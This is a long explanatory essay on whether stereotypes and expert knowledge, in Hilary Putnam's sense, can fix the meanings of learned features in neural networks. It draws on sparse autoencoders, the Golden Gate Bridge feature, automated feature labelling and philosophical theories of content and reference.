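# Can stereotypes and expert knowledge fix the meanings of learned features in neural networks?

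## Features, labels and what it means to fix a meaning

A trained neural network turns an input into an output using long lists of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. They pick out units inside a network, which they call features, and give them labels such as "errors in code" for a unit in a language model or "zinc-binding site" for a unit in a model of proteins. Other people then take these labels to describe what the network is tracking. The question of what would make such a label right is partly experimental and partly about meaning, which philosophers of language were studying well before anyone labeled a neural network.

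The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) labelled the model's feature 34M/31164353 "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. It fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and, according to Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

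The label could still be wrong if the feature fires on a lot of text that has nothing to do with the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection, estimating by eye from the published graph that the label fits only the very strong activations, fewer than a tenth of the total. It adds that in the median case, Anthropic's own scoring rates the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues agree that weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. Their possible explanations include that the feature fires weakly on neighbours of a central case, that their method separated features imperfectly, and that the label is slightly off. They also point out that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, so the activations the label fits may be the ones that matter. A fraction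 estimated by eye is weak evidence, but the objection doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

The label could also fail in the other direction, if plenty of text about the bridge did not make the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check. The critic suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase and plotting how strongly the feature fires on it. Even if the feature fires on exactly the right texts, it could have a role in the network that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes badly. We need to know what sort of thing the feature is to tell which of these has happened.

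### Activations, neurons and directions

A network computes in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as $\mathbf{a}^{(0)} = \mathbf{x}$ and each later stage as

$$\mathbf{a}^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)}),$$

with the last stage as the output. The numbers in $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ are the activations at layer $l$. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the network computes a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). The layers read from a running list, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Many of those results come from a block known as the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A neuron, in the usage of Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is one hidden unit of that block, and its activation on a given token is a single number.

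A direction is more general than a neuron. We can picture a layer's $n$ activations as a point in a space with $n$ axes, one for each neuron. A direction is any arrow in that space. It corresponds to a fixed weighting of the activations, and the point can lie more or less far along it.

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons would be convenient units to label because they are already part of the network, but cases like this led researchers at Anthropic (2023) to conclude that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

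The usual explanation for why a network ends up like this is the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) summarise, along with its weaknesses, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A space with $n$ axes can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles. If each concept turns up rarely, the network can represent each one with its own nearly perpendicular direction, with a little interference between them. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions and fires whenever one of them is active.

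The cat-and-car neuron now has a second interpretation. In the 2020 paper that made it famous, Chris Olah and colleagues stated that the neuron responds to cats and to cars, "not some subtle shared feature". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, co-author Nick Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the argument little more than a hunch. Both labels fit the pictures that made the neuron famous, but they imply different responses to other pictures. For example, a V-shaped collar on a person should activate the neuron only if the new label is correct.

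Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The essay concedes that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues concede the same but still find some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic. The number of neurons counted as polysemantic therefore depends partly on the concepts used by the person counting. Researchers still disagree about which units are right to label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), for instance, find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned alternative.

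### Sparse autoencoders

That alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came out of one. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each list of activations from a few entries of a very large learned dictionary. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations for one token, suitably scaled, and let the dictionary have $F$ entries. Encoding computes how active each entry is:

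$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is the recipe of weights for entry $i$, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Decoding adds the active entries back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

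Each $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is a direction in the original activation space, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, which pushes most entries to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length of the decoder direction because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

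Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had a dictionary of 33,554,432 entries, and the bridge feature is number 31,164,353. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of it may lie outside anything the researchers could label. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

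The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without reference to bridges or to words of any kind. Researchers hope that people will be able to recognise the parts found this way. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace (in the simplest case, a direction) and treat whether it means anything as a further empirical question. Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers prefer the word "latent" for an SAE entry, because people use "feature" for several different ideas.

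### Vehicle, content and label

Most of the confusion comes from two of those ideas. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers in which "features" sometimes means things inside the network that weights connect to each other, and sometimes things in the picture that a neuron responds to, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers of mind distinguish these as vehicle and content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the vehicle as the internal signal or aspect of activity that does the representing, and the content as the external condition that it represents. On a map, for example, the ink lines are vehicles and the coastline they represent is content.

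From here on, "feature" always means the vehicle, such as a neuron, a direction or an SAE entry. A label is a string of words that a researcher or another model has written down, and is distinct from both the vehicle and its content. A feature can have definite content and still have a bad label. A plausible label can also be given to a feature with no content, because people are good at finding a theme in twenty snippets of text.

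The hard part is saying what gives a feature its content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If every cat-shaped thing in the training pictures was a cat, the pictures alone don't determine whether the feature means "cat" or "cat-shaped". The content might depend on the inputs that activate the feature, the outputs it leads to, the examples in the training data, its relations to other features, or some mixture of these. Philosophers have defended theories of several of these kinds for animal and human minds, but none is generally accepted.

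### Three senses of "fix"

People who say that something fixes a feature's meaning may mean that it *determines* the meaning, for example by making the feature represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. A theory of content tries to identify the facts that determine meaning, which hold whether or not anybody knows about them.

In interpretability, fixing a meaning more often means giving evidence of it. The texts that most strongly activate a feature help to show what it means, but they don't give it that meaning. Even good evidence can be compatible with other interpretations. For example, Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding on a technique that removes a concept from a network's activations so that researchers can see what changes. Harding argues that the technique fails to distinguish the content being tested from confounding content.

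Engineers can also try to force a meaning on a feature during training. One example is the concept bottleneck model, which is trained to predict a set of named concepts as an intermediate step toward its answer. Sharkey and colleagues list it among networks that are interpretable by design.

Suppose radiologists mark ten thousand X-rays for bone spurs. A researcher can compare an existing feature with the marks as evidence of what it represents. An engineer can also try to impose a meaning on a unit by penalising it in training whenever its output doesn't match the marks. Neither use shows that the radiologists' concept determines what the feature or unit represents. If one hospital stamped the films of suspected cases, the unit may have learned to detect the stamp.

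### What a label can claim

A short label also doesn't specify which fact about the feature it describes. "Errors in code" could describe what activates the feature, how it affects the output, or what the network uses it for.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish evidence about what activates a feature from evidence about how it affects the model's behaviour. They first noticed one feature when it fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on the misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so "errors in code" described it better than "typos in code". Because these observations show only what activates the feature, the researchers ran separate experiments on behaviour. When they held the feature at three times its maximum, the model invented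 an error message for a correct program. When they held it at a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug.

A description of what activates a neuron can differ from a description of what the neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output in two very different contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron activates never mentions John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has one simple effect on the output.

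A claim about what the network *uses* a feature for goes further than either. Holding a feature at several times its maximum activation shows what it can do in a state the network may never reach by itself, which may differ from what it contributes on an ordinary input. Templeton and colleagues come closer to showing use with another feature, which fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. It ranks among the ten features with the strongest attributions (estimates of how much each feature contributes to the answer) when the model works out the result of such code. When the researchers activated it on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. Together, these observations make a fair case that the model uses the feature to represent addition, though none of them would be enough alone.

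Readers tend to take a feature's label as a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem for automatically written descriptions. Readers assume that a description names the concept behind the feature, but the usual test shows only that it predicts when the feature fires on new text. The test does not confirm the feature's causal role.

### Stereotypes and experts

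People who write labels draw mostly on their sense of what typical cases look like and on specialist knowledge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave both a place in the meaning of ordinary words. "Stereotype" here means what it did for Putnam, the typical properties that ordinary speakers associate with a word, and not a social prejudice. Some things the word applies to may lack those properties. Expert knowledge is whatever specialists use to tell real cases from lookalikes, including annotations, databases, tests and rules. The question is whether stereotypes and expert knowledge can determine, reveal or impose the meaning of a feature that a network has learned, and what else is needed when they cannot.

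## Putnam's account of stereotypes and experts, applied to features

Putnam (1970) argues in *Is Semantics Possible?* that most nouns can't be defined by a list of properties. He developed his theory in two papers, against the view, which many philosophers then took for granted, that knowing what a word means is having the right description in mind. On that view, the meaning of "lemon" is a list of properties, such as yellow peel and a tart taste, and anything with all of them is a lemon. If most nouns had such lists, feature labels would be fairly easy to check, because a researcher could write down the list for a label and see whether the feature fires on the things that satisfy it.

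### What a stereotype leaves open

Abnormal members are the obvious problem for this definition. A green lemon that never ripens is still a lemon, and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Putnam's attempt to repair the definition also fails. He defines a lemon as anything belonging to a natural kind whose *normal* members have yellow peel and a tart taste. (A natural kind is a class whose typical properties have a common underlying explanation, which for lemons is their chromosomes.) But it could turn out that normal lemons are blue and growers have only ever raised atypical yellow ones. The yellow fruit in the shops would still be lemons. Adding "or whose normal members people once believed to be yellow and tart" makes the definition too broad. If some ancient people knew only a few freak oranges that looked and tasted like lemons, and took them for typical oranges, every orange today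 would count as a lemon.

Putnam keeps the list but gives it another job. It is a stereotype, which a speaker has to know in order to count as having acquired the word. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired "tiger". But the presence of stripes in the stereotype doesn't imply that all tigers, most tigers or even any tigers have stripes. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, gives the example of gold, whose stereotype includes being yellow although pure gold is supposedly nearly white. (Pure gold is in fact yellow. The slip rather helps the theory, since no reader would conclude that Putnam's word "gold" referred to some other metal.)

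Some stereotypes narrow down what a word applies to much more than others. The tiger stereotype is enough for most people to recognise a tiger. Putnam's stereotypes of elms and beeches were both just that of a common deciduous tree, and he admitted that he couldn't tell the two apart. Even so, his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

In the 1970 paper, Putnam describes a community that has only the stereotype of aluminium. Colonists on a distant planet remember that it is a light metal that makes durable pans and doesn't seem to rust. Nobody remembers its atomic weight, or anything else that would distinguish it from molybdenum. They have some of each metal on their ship and guess wrongly which is which. From then on, "aluminium" means molybdenum in the colony, though everyone has the right stereotype. Putnam says that giving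 the colonists a test for aluminium, or a labelled sample from which to work one out, would be enough to prevent this. Any test would do, because no particular test is part of the word's meaning.

### Twin Earth

In the 1975 paper, Putnam argues that two assumptions cannot both be true: that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of the speaker's psychological state, and that meaning determines extension. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a compound with a long formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ is indistinguishable from H₂O, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two apart. Suppose an English speaker on Earth at that time had a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same beliefs, sensations and inner monologue. The Earth speaker's "water" applied to H₂O and the counterpart's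 to XYZ, so the word's extension differed even though the speakers' psychological states were the same.

The local liquid makes the difference. When someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is water", the word comes to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. If $s$ is the stuff in the glass in the actual world, Putnam's rule is that for every possible world $W$ and every $x$ in $W$,

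$$x \text{ is water} \iff x \text{ is the same liquid as } s.$$

Putnam rejects the alternative that replaces $s$ with $s_W$, whatever fills the glass in world $W$. On that reading, water would be XYZ in any world where XYZ filled the glasses. Putnam holds instead that the glasses in such a world contain XYZ and no water.

The rule has conditions. If the glass holds gin, the speaker doesn't intend the definition to stand. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research, and every answer is open to revision. The samples may also turn out to share no single nature. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and cases of some diseases share only their symptoms. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, Putnam says, there would have been two kinds of water. "Same liquid" means agreement in *important* physical properties,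 and which properties are important depends on people's interests.

### The division of linguistic labour

Nobody in 1750 could tell water from XYZ, but some people can tell elms from beeches, and the rest of us rely on them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings, sell them or talk about the gold standard all need the word "gold", but they don't all need to be able to detect fakes, because they can ask someone who can. Putnam says words are more like a steamship, which takes several people to operate, than a hammer. So a translator who wants to know which of two ancient Greek tree names means "elm" has to ask a Greek who could tell elms from beeches, not just any speaker.

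Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis comes to believe that it has spread to the thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. The patient's belief was about arthritis all along, and was false. Burge then imagines a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh. A patient there with the same bodily history would have had a different belief, and a true one. What a person believes therefore depends on how other people use the word, even when that person partly misunderstands it.

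Expert judgment does not settle what a word applies to either, because experts can all be wrong together. Archimedes was presumably as good a judge of gold as anyone of his time. Suppose there was a metal that no test of the time could distinguish from gold, though modern tests easily can. Putnam holds that Archimedes' word for gold did not apply to it. He argues that we could have run experiments with Archimedes watching. The metal might have separated into two others when melted, and Archimedes would have seen that it behaved unlike the rest of what he called gold. Putnam thinks that anyone who still denies there was a fact about what the word applied to is giving up the notion of extension altogether. So experts have better ways of finding out what belongs to a kind, but their verdicts are correct only if the thing has the same nature as the standard samples.

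Putnam ends by proposing a standard form for describing a word's meaning, with at least four parts. Syntactic markers give the word's grammatical category, and semantic markers give broad classifications that people would find very hard to revise, such as "animal" or "liquid". The form also includes the stereotype and the extension. The entries for "water" on the two planets are as follows.

| Part of the description | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
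|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete | mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid | natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | the same |
| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

In Putnam's description of a word's meaning, every part except the extension is a hypothesis about what an individual speaker knows. Listing "H₂O" as the extension of "water" doesn't imply that the speaker, or even the speaker's society, knows any chemistry.

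### Do speakers follow appearance or nature?

Putnam answers an unnamed critic who held that in ordinary use anything with enough of a lemon's surface characteristics is a lemon, and that genetics matters only when "lemon" is a scientific term. Putnam replies that a machine that looked and tasted like a lemon would then be one, which he considers a very deviant use of the word. Deviant uses do exist, as when people call a plastic lemon a lemon. The linguist Jerrold Katz disagreed with Putnam about a different case, in which the animals we call cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Putnam would say that cats have turned out to be robots, while Katz would say that there are no cats.

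Both sides appeal to what speakers would say, and psychologists have since asked speakers. Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, Word Use, and Concepts*, used stories of this kind, including ones about robot cats. People's answers did not consistently follow underlying nature, and some people accepted statements that contradict each other on Putnam's theory. Barbara Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked people how much H₂O various liquids contain. Their estimates did not separate the liquids they call water from those they don't; tea, for example, is nearly all H₂O but is not called water. Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for also seemed to matter. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O*, found that people tend to say the liquid in Twin Earth cases is water in one sense but not in another.

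Putnam can partly answer Malt. Twin Earth is meant to show that nothing can be water without being H₂O, and the tea example shows only that a liquid can be mostly H₂O without being called "water". The 2020 result is harder for him to answer. He allowed that kind words have several senses but held that underlying nature determines the predominant one, and these experiments make that doubtful as a general claim about speakers. They are much weaker evidence for the old theory, since people who deny in any sense that XYZ is water are not going by a list of surface properties.

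The mixed results mean that a researcher who labels a feature just "lemon" has left the label ambiguous. If a feature in an image model activates as strongly on plastic lemons as on real ones, the label is too narrow if "lemon" means the fruit, but it may be exactly right if "lemon" means anything that looks like one.

### The label's extension and the feature's

Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires on certain photographs of trees. A researcher who can't tell tree species apart shows a botanist the twenty photographs that activate the unit most strongly. The botanist says they are all elms, and the researcher labels the unit "elm".

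On Putnam's account, the label "elm" has a definite extension, which botanists and the trees themselves fix, whatever the researcher knows. This doesn't determine whether the unit also fires on beeches. If it does, the label still means *elm* but describes the unit incorrectly. The colonists' mistake was different because their whole community adopted "aluminium" as its name for molybdenum, which changed the word's meaning there, whereas writing "elm" next to a unit doesn't make the network a user of the word.

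The botanist's sorting is useful evidence about the unit, as the radiologists' marks on X-rays were. But the practice that gives experts authority over the word "elm" does not give them authority over the unit.

Perhaps a feature means whatever has the same nature as the examples that shaped it in training, just as "water" means whatever has the same nature as the liquid in the glass. This raises the same difficulty as cats and cat-shaped things, because the trees in those photographs are all elms but also all deciduous. For "water", the marker "liquid" and the speaker's interest in what the stuff is made of help pick out the relevant kind of sameness. Training has no obvious equivalent. If telling elms from beeches never improved the classifier's predictions, nothing in training made species the relevant kind. We could let the researcher's interests decide, but then we would only be describing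 the extension of the researcher's word again.

Twin Earth also makes it awkward to give features contents of Putnam's kind, because measurements inside a network could not alone settle what those contents are. Two copies of a network trained on matching data, one on each planet, will have identical weights and activations. But if their features get their contents the way "water" gets its extension, one network has a feature about H₂O and the other has a feature about XYZ. A researcher might reasonably not care about this difference, since the two features have the same effects and would misfire on the same inputs. That researcher would be using a narrower notion of content than Putnam's, which is sensible for many purposes, but the label "water" would then be more specific than the researcher intends, because the English word excludes XYZ.

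### Can a network inherit reference?

So far, the network has been an object that people describe. But a language model also produces words, which it learned from people who use them to refer to things. If the model takes part in the practice of deferring to experts, its word "elm" might refer to elms for the same reason that Putnam's did.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words might refer to things. According to Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, their argument is that a model's inputs are strings with histories that connect them to what they refer to, rather than bare strings of symbols. In one of their examples, Luke reads a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano and repeats it. He knows nothing true about Peano but still refers to him, because the name's history leads back to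 Peano. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that we can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without perceptual contact because our community has a history of using the name, and that models trained on that community's products may inherit reference in much the same way.

Ostertag has two objections. The first is that Saul Kripke, whose theory of names the argument draws on, required each person who picks up a name to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. It is an open question whether language models have such intentions. The second is that a word's history alone doesn't single out a referent. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ in the word's history, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present whenever H₂O was.

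Ostertag points out that chemists don't use "water" only for pure H₂O, so we can't get round this by appealing to such a use among experts. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a water bath wants water with a normal mix of isotopes, but the same request means something else in an isotopically sensitive study. This is a problem for Putnam's experts too, though probably a smaller one, because his speaker points and says "this *liquid*", which already rules out oxygen. But the marker "liquid" is part of what a speaker knows, and Mandelkern and Linzen's shortcut was meant to avoid relying on what the speaker knows or believes. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have the right intentions, or if deference turns out not to be necessary for reference.

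Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion is about words. Speakers have passed the word "elm" down for centuries, and feature 34M/31164353 has no such history. A model might refer to elms when it writes "elm" even if the internal feature that a researcher has labelled "elm" responds to the string of letters, including in "Elm Street". Burge extends the argument from words to thoughts, but his example relies on a patient who defers, in the sense of accepting the doctor's correction. A chatbot told that the tree is a beech will often change its answer, which is at least something like deferring. But the whole system does this, and the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so its "elm" feature still responds to the same things.

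### Anchoring content in training

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also want an externalist theory, one on which content depends partly on things outside the system, but they think existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings. In their example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and her bank turns her down because of it. It is hard to explain with existing theories why this output means that Lucie is a high risk, because nobody ever pointed at the property of being high risk and named it for SmartCredit, and SmartCredit has no intention to use a term as others do.

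Cappelen and Dever look for something in the program's history that does the same job at a more abstract level. People marked each training case "high risk" or "low risk" by hand. Training then scored the network's outputs against those marks and adjusted the weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors the output to the property of being high risk. On their view, looking for the content in the network's weights is like examining a banknote's threads to find out why it is valuable.

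They are open about how much this leaves to settle. Suppose that a programmer marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk by mistake. The output might be anchored to the property that the programmer had in mind, or to the one that the marked cases really share, which is being high risk *or being one of A, B and C*. The choice of scoring rule might matter too. Take an applicant who really is high risk, and let $p$ be the probability that the program gives to this. Two common penalties are

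$$\text{Brier: } (1-p)^2 + (0-(1-p))^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log-loss: } -\log_{10} p.$$

If $p$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only from 1.960 to 1.996, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3. Suppose the program tends to be confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. The output might then mean "high risk" on a theory that ties content to one rule, and "bitcoin speculator or high risk" on a theory that ties it to the other.

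Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by asking which would give the program's users the most knowledge. The answer depends on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and on whether the bank has a policy of refusing them, so the same program could mean different things at two banks with different lending policies. That may be tolerable if content is meant to help customers and bankers interpret the output. But it is a problem for anyone who wants content to explain what the network does, because the lending policy has no effect on the calculation.

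The proposal is also about outputs. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work, and their account doesn't simply carry over to the features in a sparse autoencoder, which trains without labels and so has nothing of the right kind to anchor them. The account fits better where people do train a unit on a named concept. Even there it would tell us what the unit is *supposed* to mean, which is useful for deciding what counts as an error, and it would leave open what property the unit tracks. Cappelen and Dever make this last point themselves about a stop-sign detector. It responds to some complicated structural property that most of the positive training pictures have and most of the negative ones lack, and small changes to an image can separate that property from being a stop sign. (For other parts of content they turn to theories based on function.)

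### Meaning from relations inside the system

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for meaning in a system's internal states, where Cappelen and Dever say not to look. They hold that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role, meaning its relations to the system's other internal states. For example, we know what a postage stamp is although none of the typical physical features of stamps is essential. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, so long as people pay for it and use it to get a letter delivered. On this view, nobody can work out a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, and we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the geometry of colour space, and that people have aligned word representations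 learned separately in two languages well enough to translate between them.

If that is right, labelling features one at a time is a questionable method. A feature's content would depend on what it excites, suppresses and combines with, and a list of the examples that activate it most strongly would show very little of this.

Elm and beech are an obvious problem for theories that define a concept by its role, meaning its relations to other concepts. Putnam's concepts of the two trees had the same relations to *tree*, *leaf* and everything else, apart from their names, yet they had different extensions. A defender could add deference to the role, so that part of the role of *elm* is "whatever the experts call an elm". This accounts for Putnam's ignorance, but the experts and the trees now help fix the extension, so the defender has conceded most of Putnam's point. Putnam later argued that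 relations among symbols leave reference open on a much larger scale. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, and cite Putnam for the cases where it matters.

An example from Piantadosi and Hill shows how the two views would disagree about a real label. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, had no zinc ions in its training data. According to Piantadosi and Hill, it still often infers the ion's location perfectly and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly. If a feature helped it do so, the feature's role would be a good reason to label it "zinc-binding site". But cobalt can occupy many of the same sites, and a network given no data on metals has little basis for determining which one was there.

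## Writing a label from typical examples

The website Neuronpedia lists the features of many open models together with their labels. Feature 9744 in one of its SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has two labels written by different language models, "stereotypes and related terms" (gpt-3.5-turbo) and "references to stereotypes" (gpt-4o-mini). Both use the word in its everyday sense, not Putnam's. The labels agree, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the feature responds to the word "stereotype" or to stereotyping, which can occur without the word, as in a claim that all accountants are dull.

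To label a feature, a researcher usually runs a large body of text through the network and records how strongly the feature activates on each token. Neuronpedia's sample for this SAE has about 3.1 million tokens, and the feature is active on 0.018% of tokens, which would be fewer than 600 in that sample. The researcher keeps the passages with the strongest activations. A person or a language model reads them, writes a phrase for what they have in common, and stores it next to the feature's number.

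### From a fixed list to free text

An earlier method chose labels from a list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit of an image network, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions. Let $U_i$ be the region of image $i$ where the unit is above its threshold, and $C_i$ the region marked as showing a given concept. The unit's score for the concept is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

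$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i |U_i \cap C_i|}{\sum_i |U_i \cup C_i|}$$

The unit received the label with the highest score, as long as that score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since perfect overlap would score 1.

Bau and colleagues point out that a unit for a concept missing from the list will score badly, however clear the concept is. In the first layer, where the list had too few words for simple visual patterns, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels for interpretable units, compared with 71% in the last convolutional layer. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", a label that would also fit window blinds.

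In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced the list with free text by having GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to the research group EleutherAI, GPT-4 saw each passage as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one. There was a practical reason to rely on strongly activating passages, which led to better labels than random passages, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*.

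Most of the labels scored poorly, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident ones. OpenAI adds in its summary of the work that a neuron might represent a concept people have no word for. A label may also correctly describe when a neuron activates without explaining what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be helping the network capitalise the next word or count sentences.

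EleutherAI has since estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Why the result is a stereotype

A label written this way is close to a stereotype in Putnam's sense. It gives the properties that typical cases share, as "yellow and tart" does for lemons, but it doesn't determine what else activates the feature. The weaker activations were left out, so the labeller hasn't seen the equivalent of a green lemon. The labeller also hasn't seen lookalikes that fail to activate the feature. As with the elm photographs, labels of different breadth may fit every example, and the labeller has to pick the one that seems most natural.

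In Putnam's case, nobody in 1750 could test whether a liquid was H₂O, but a researcher can find out how a feature responds to any text by running the network on it. So the information missing from the label is easy to get, if somebody thinks to look for it.

Many researchers now show the labeller weaker examples too. *DECODE* (2026) uses five examples from each of four bands of activation strength and collects three independent labels per feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses only the ten strongest sentences. Wider sampling helps the labeller account for atypical cases, such as green lemons, but not rule out lookalikes, because the labeller still sees only inputs that activate the feature. Labels also have little room for exceptions,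 since they are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Labels from effects on the output

A labeller can also start from what the feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways of doing this. The first, VocabProj, needs no example texts. It takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and computes

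$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f),$$

where LayerNorm is the network's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. High scores belong to tokens that the feature promotes, and low scores to tokens that it suppresses. A language model reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest and writes a label. The second method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and picks out the tokens whose scores change most on average.

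Neuronpedia's list of tokens promoted by feature 9744 starts with forms of "stereotype" and later includes "portrayal", "depictions", "caricature" and the start of "cliché". This suggests a somewhat wider theme than either label, perhaps how people or groups are depicted.

Input-based and output-based labels can differ a lot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war. Neither description is much use alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared input-based and VocabProj labels for 100 SAE features by hand. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output-based label was more general, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Every label in the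 comparison had passed the test for its own kind, so we can't attribute the differences to bad labelling.

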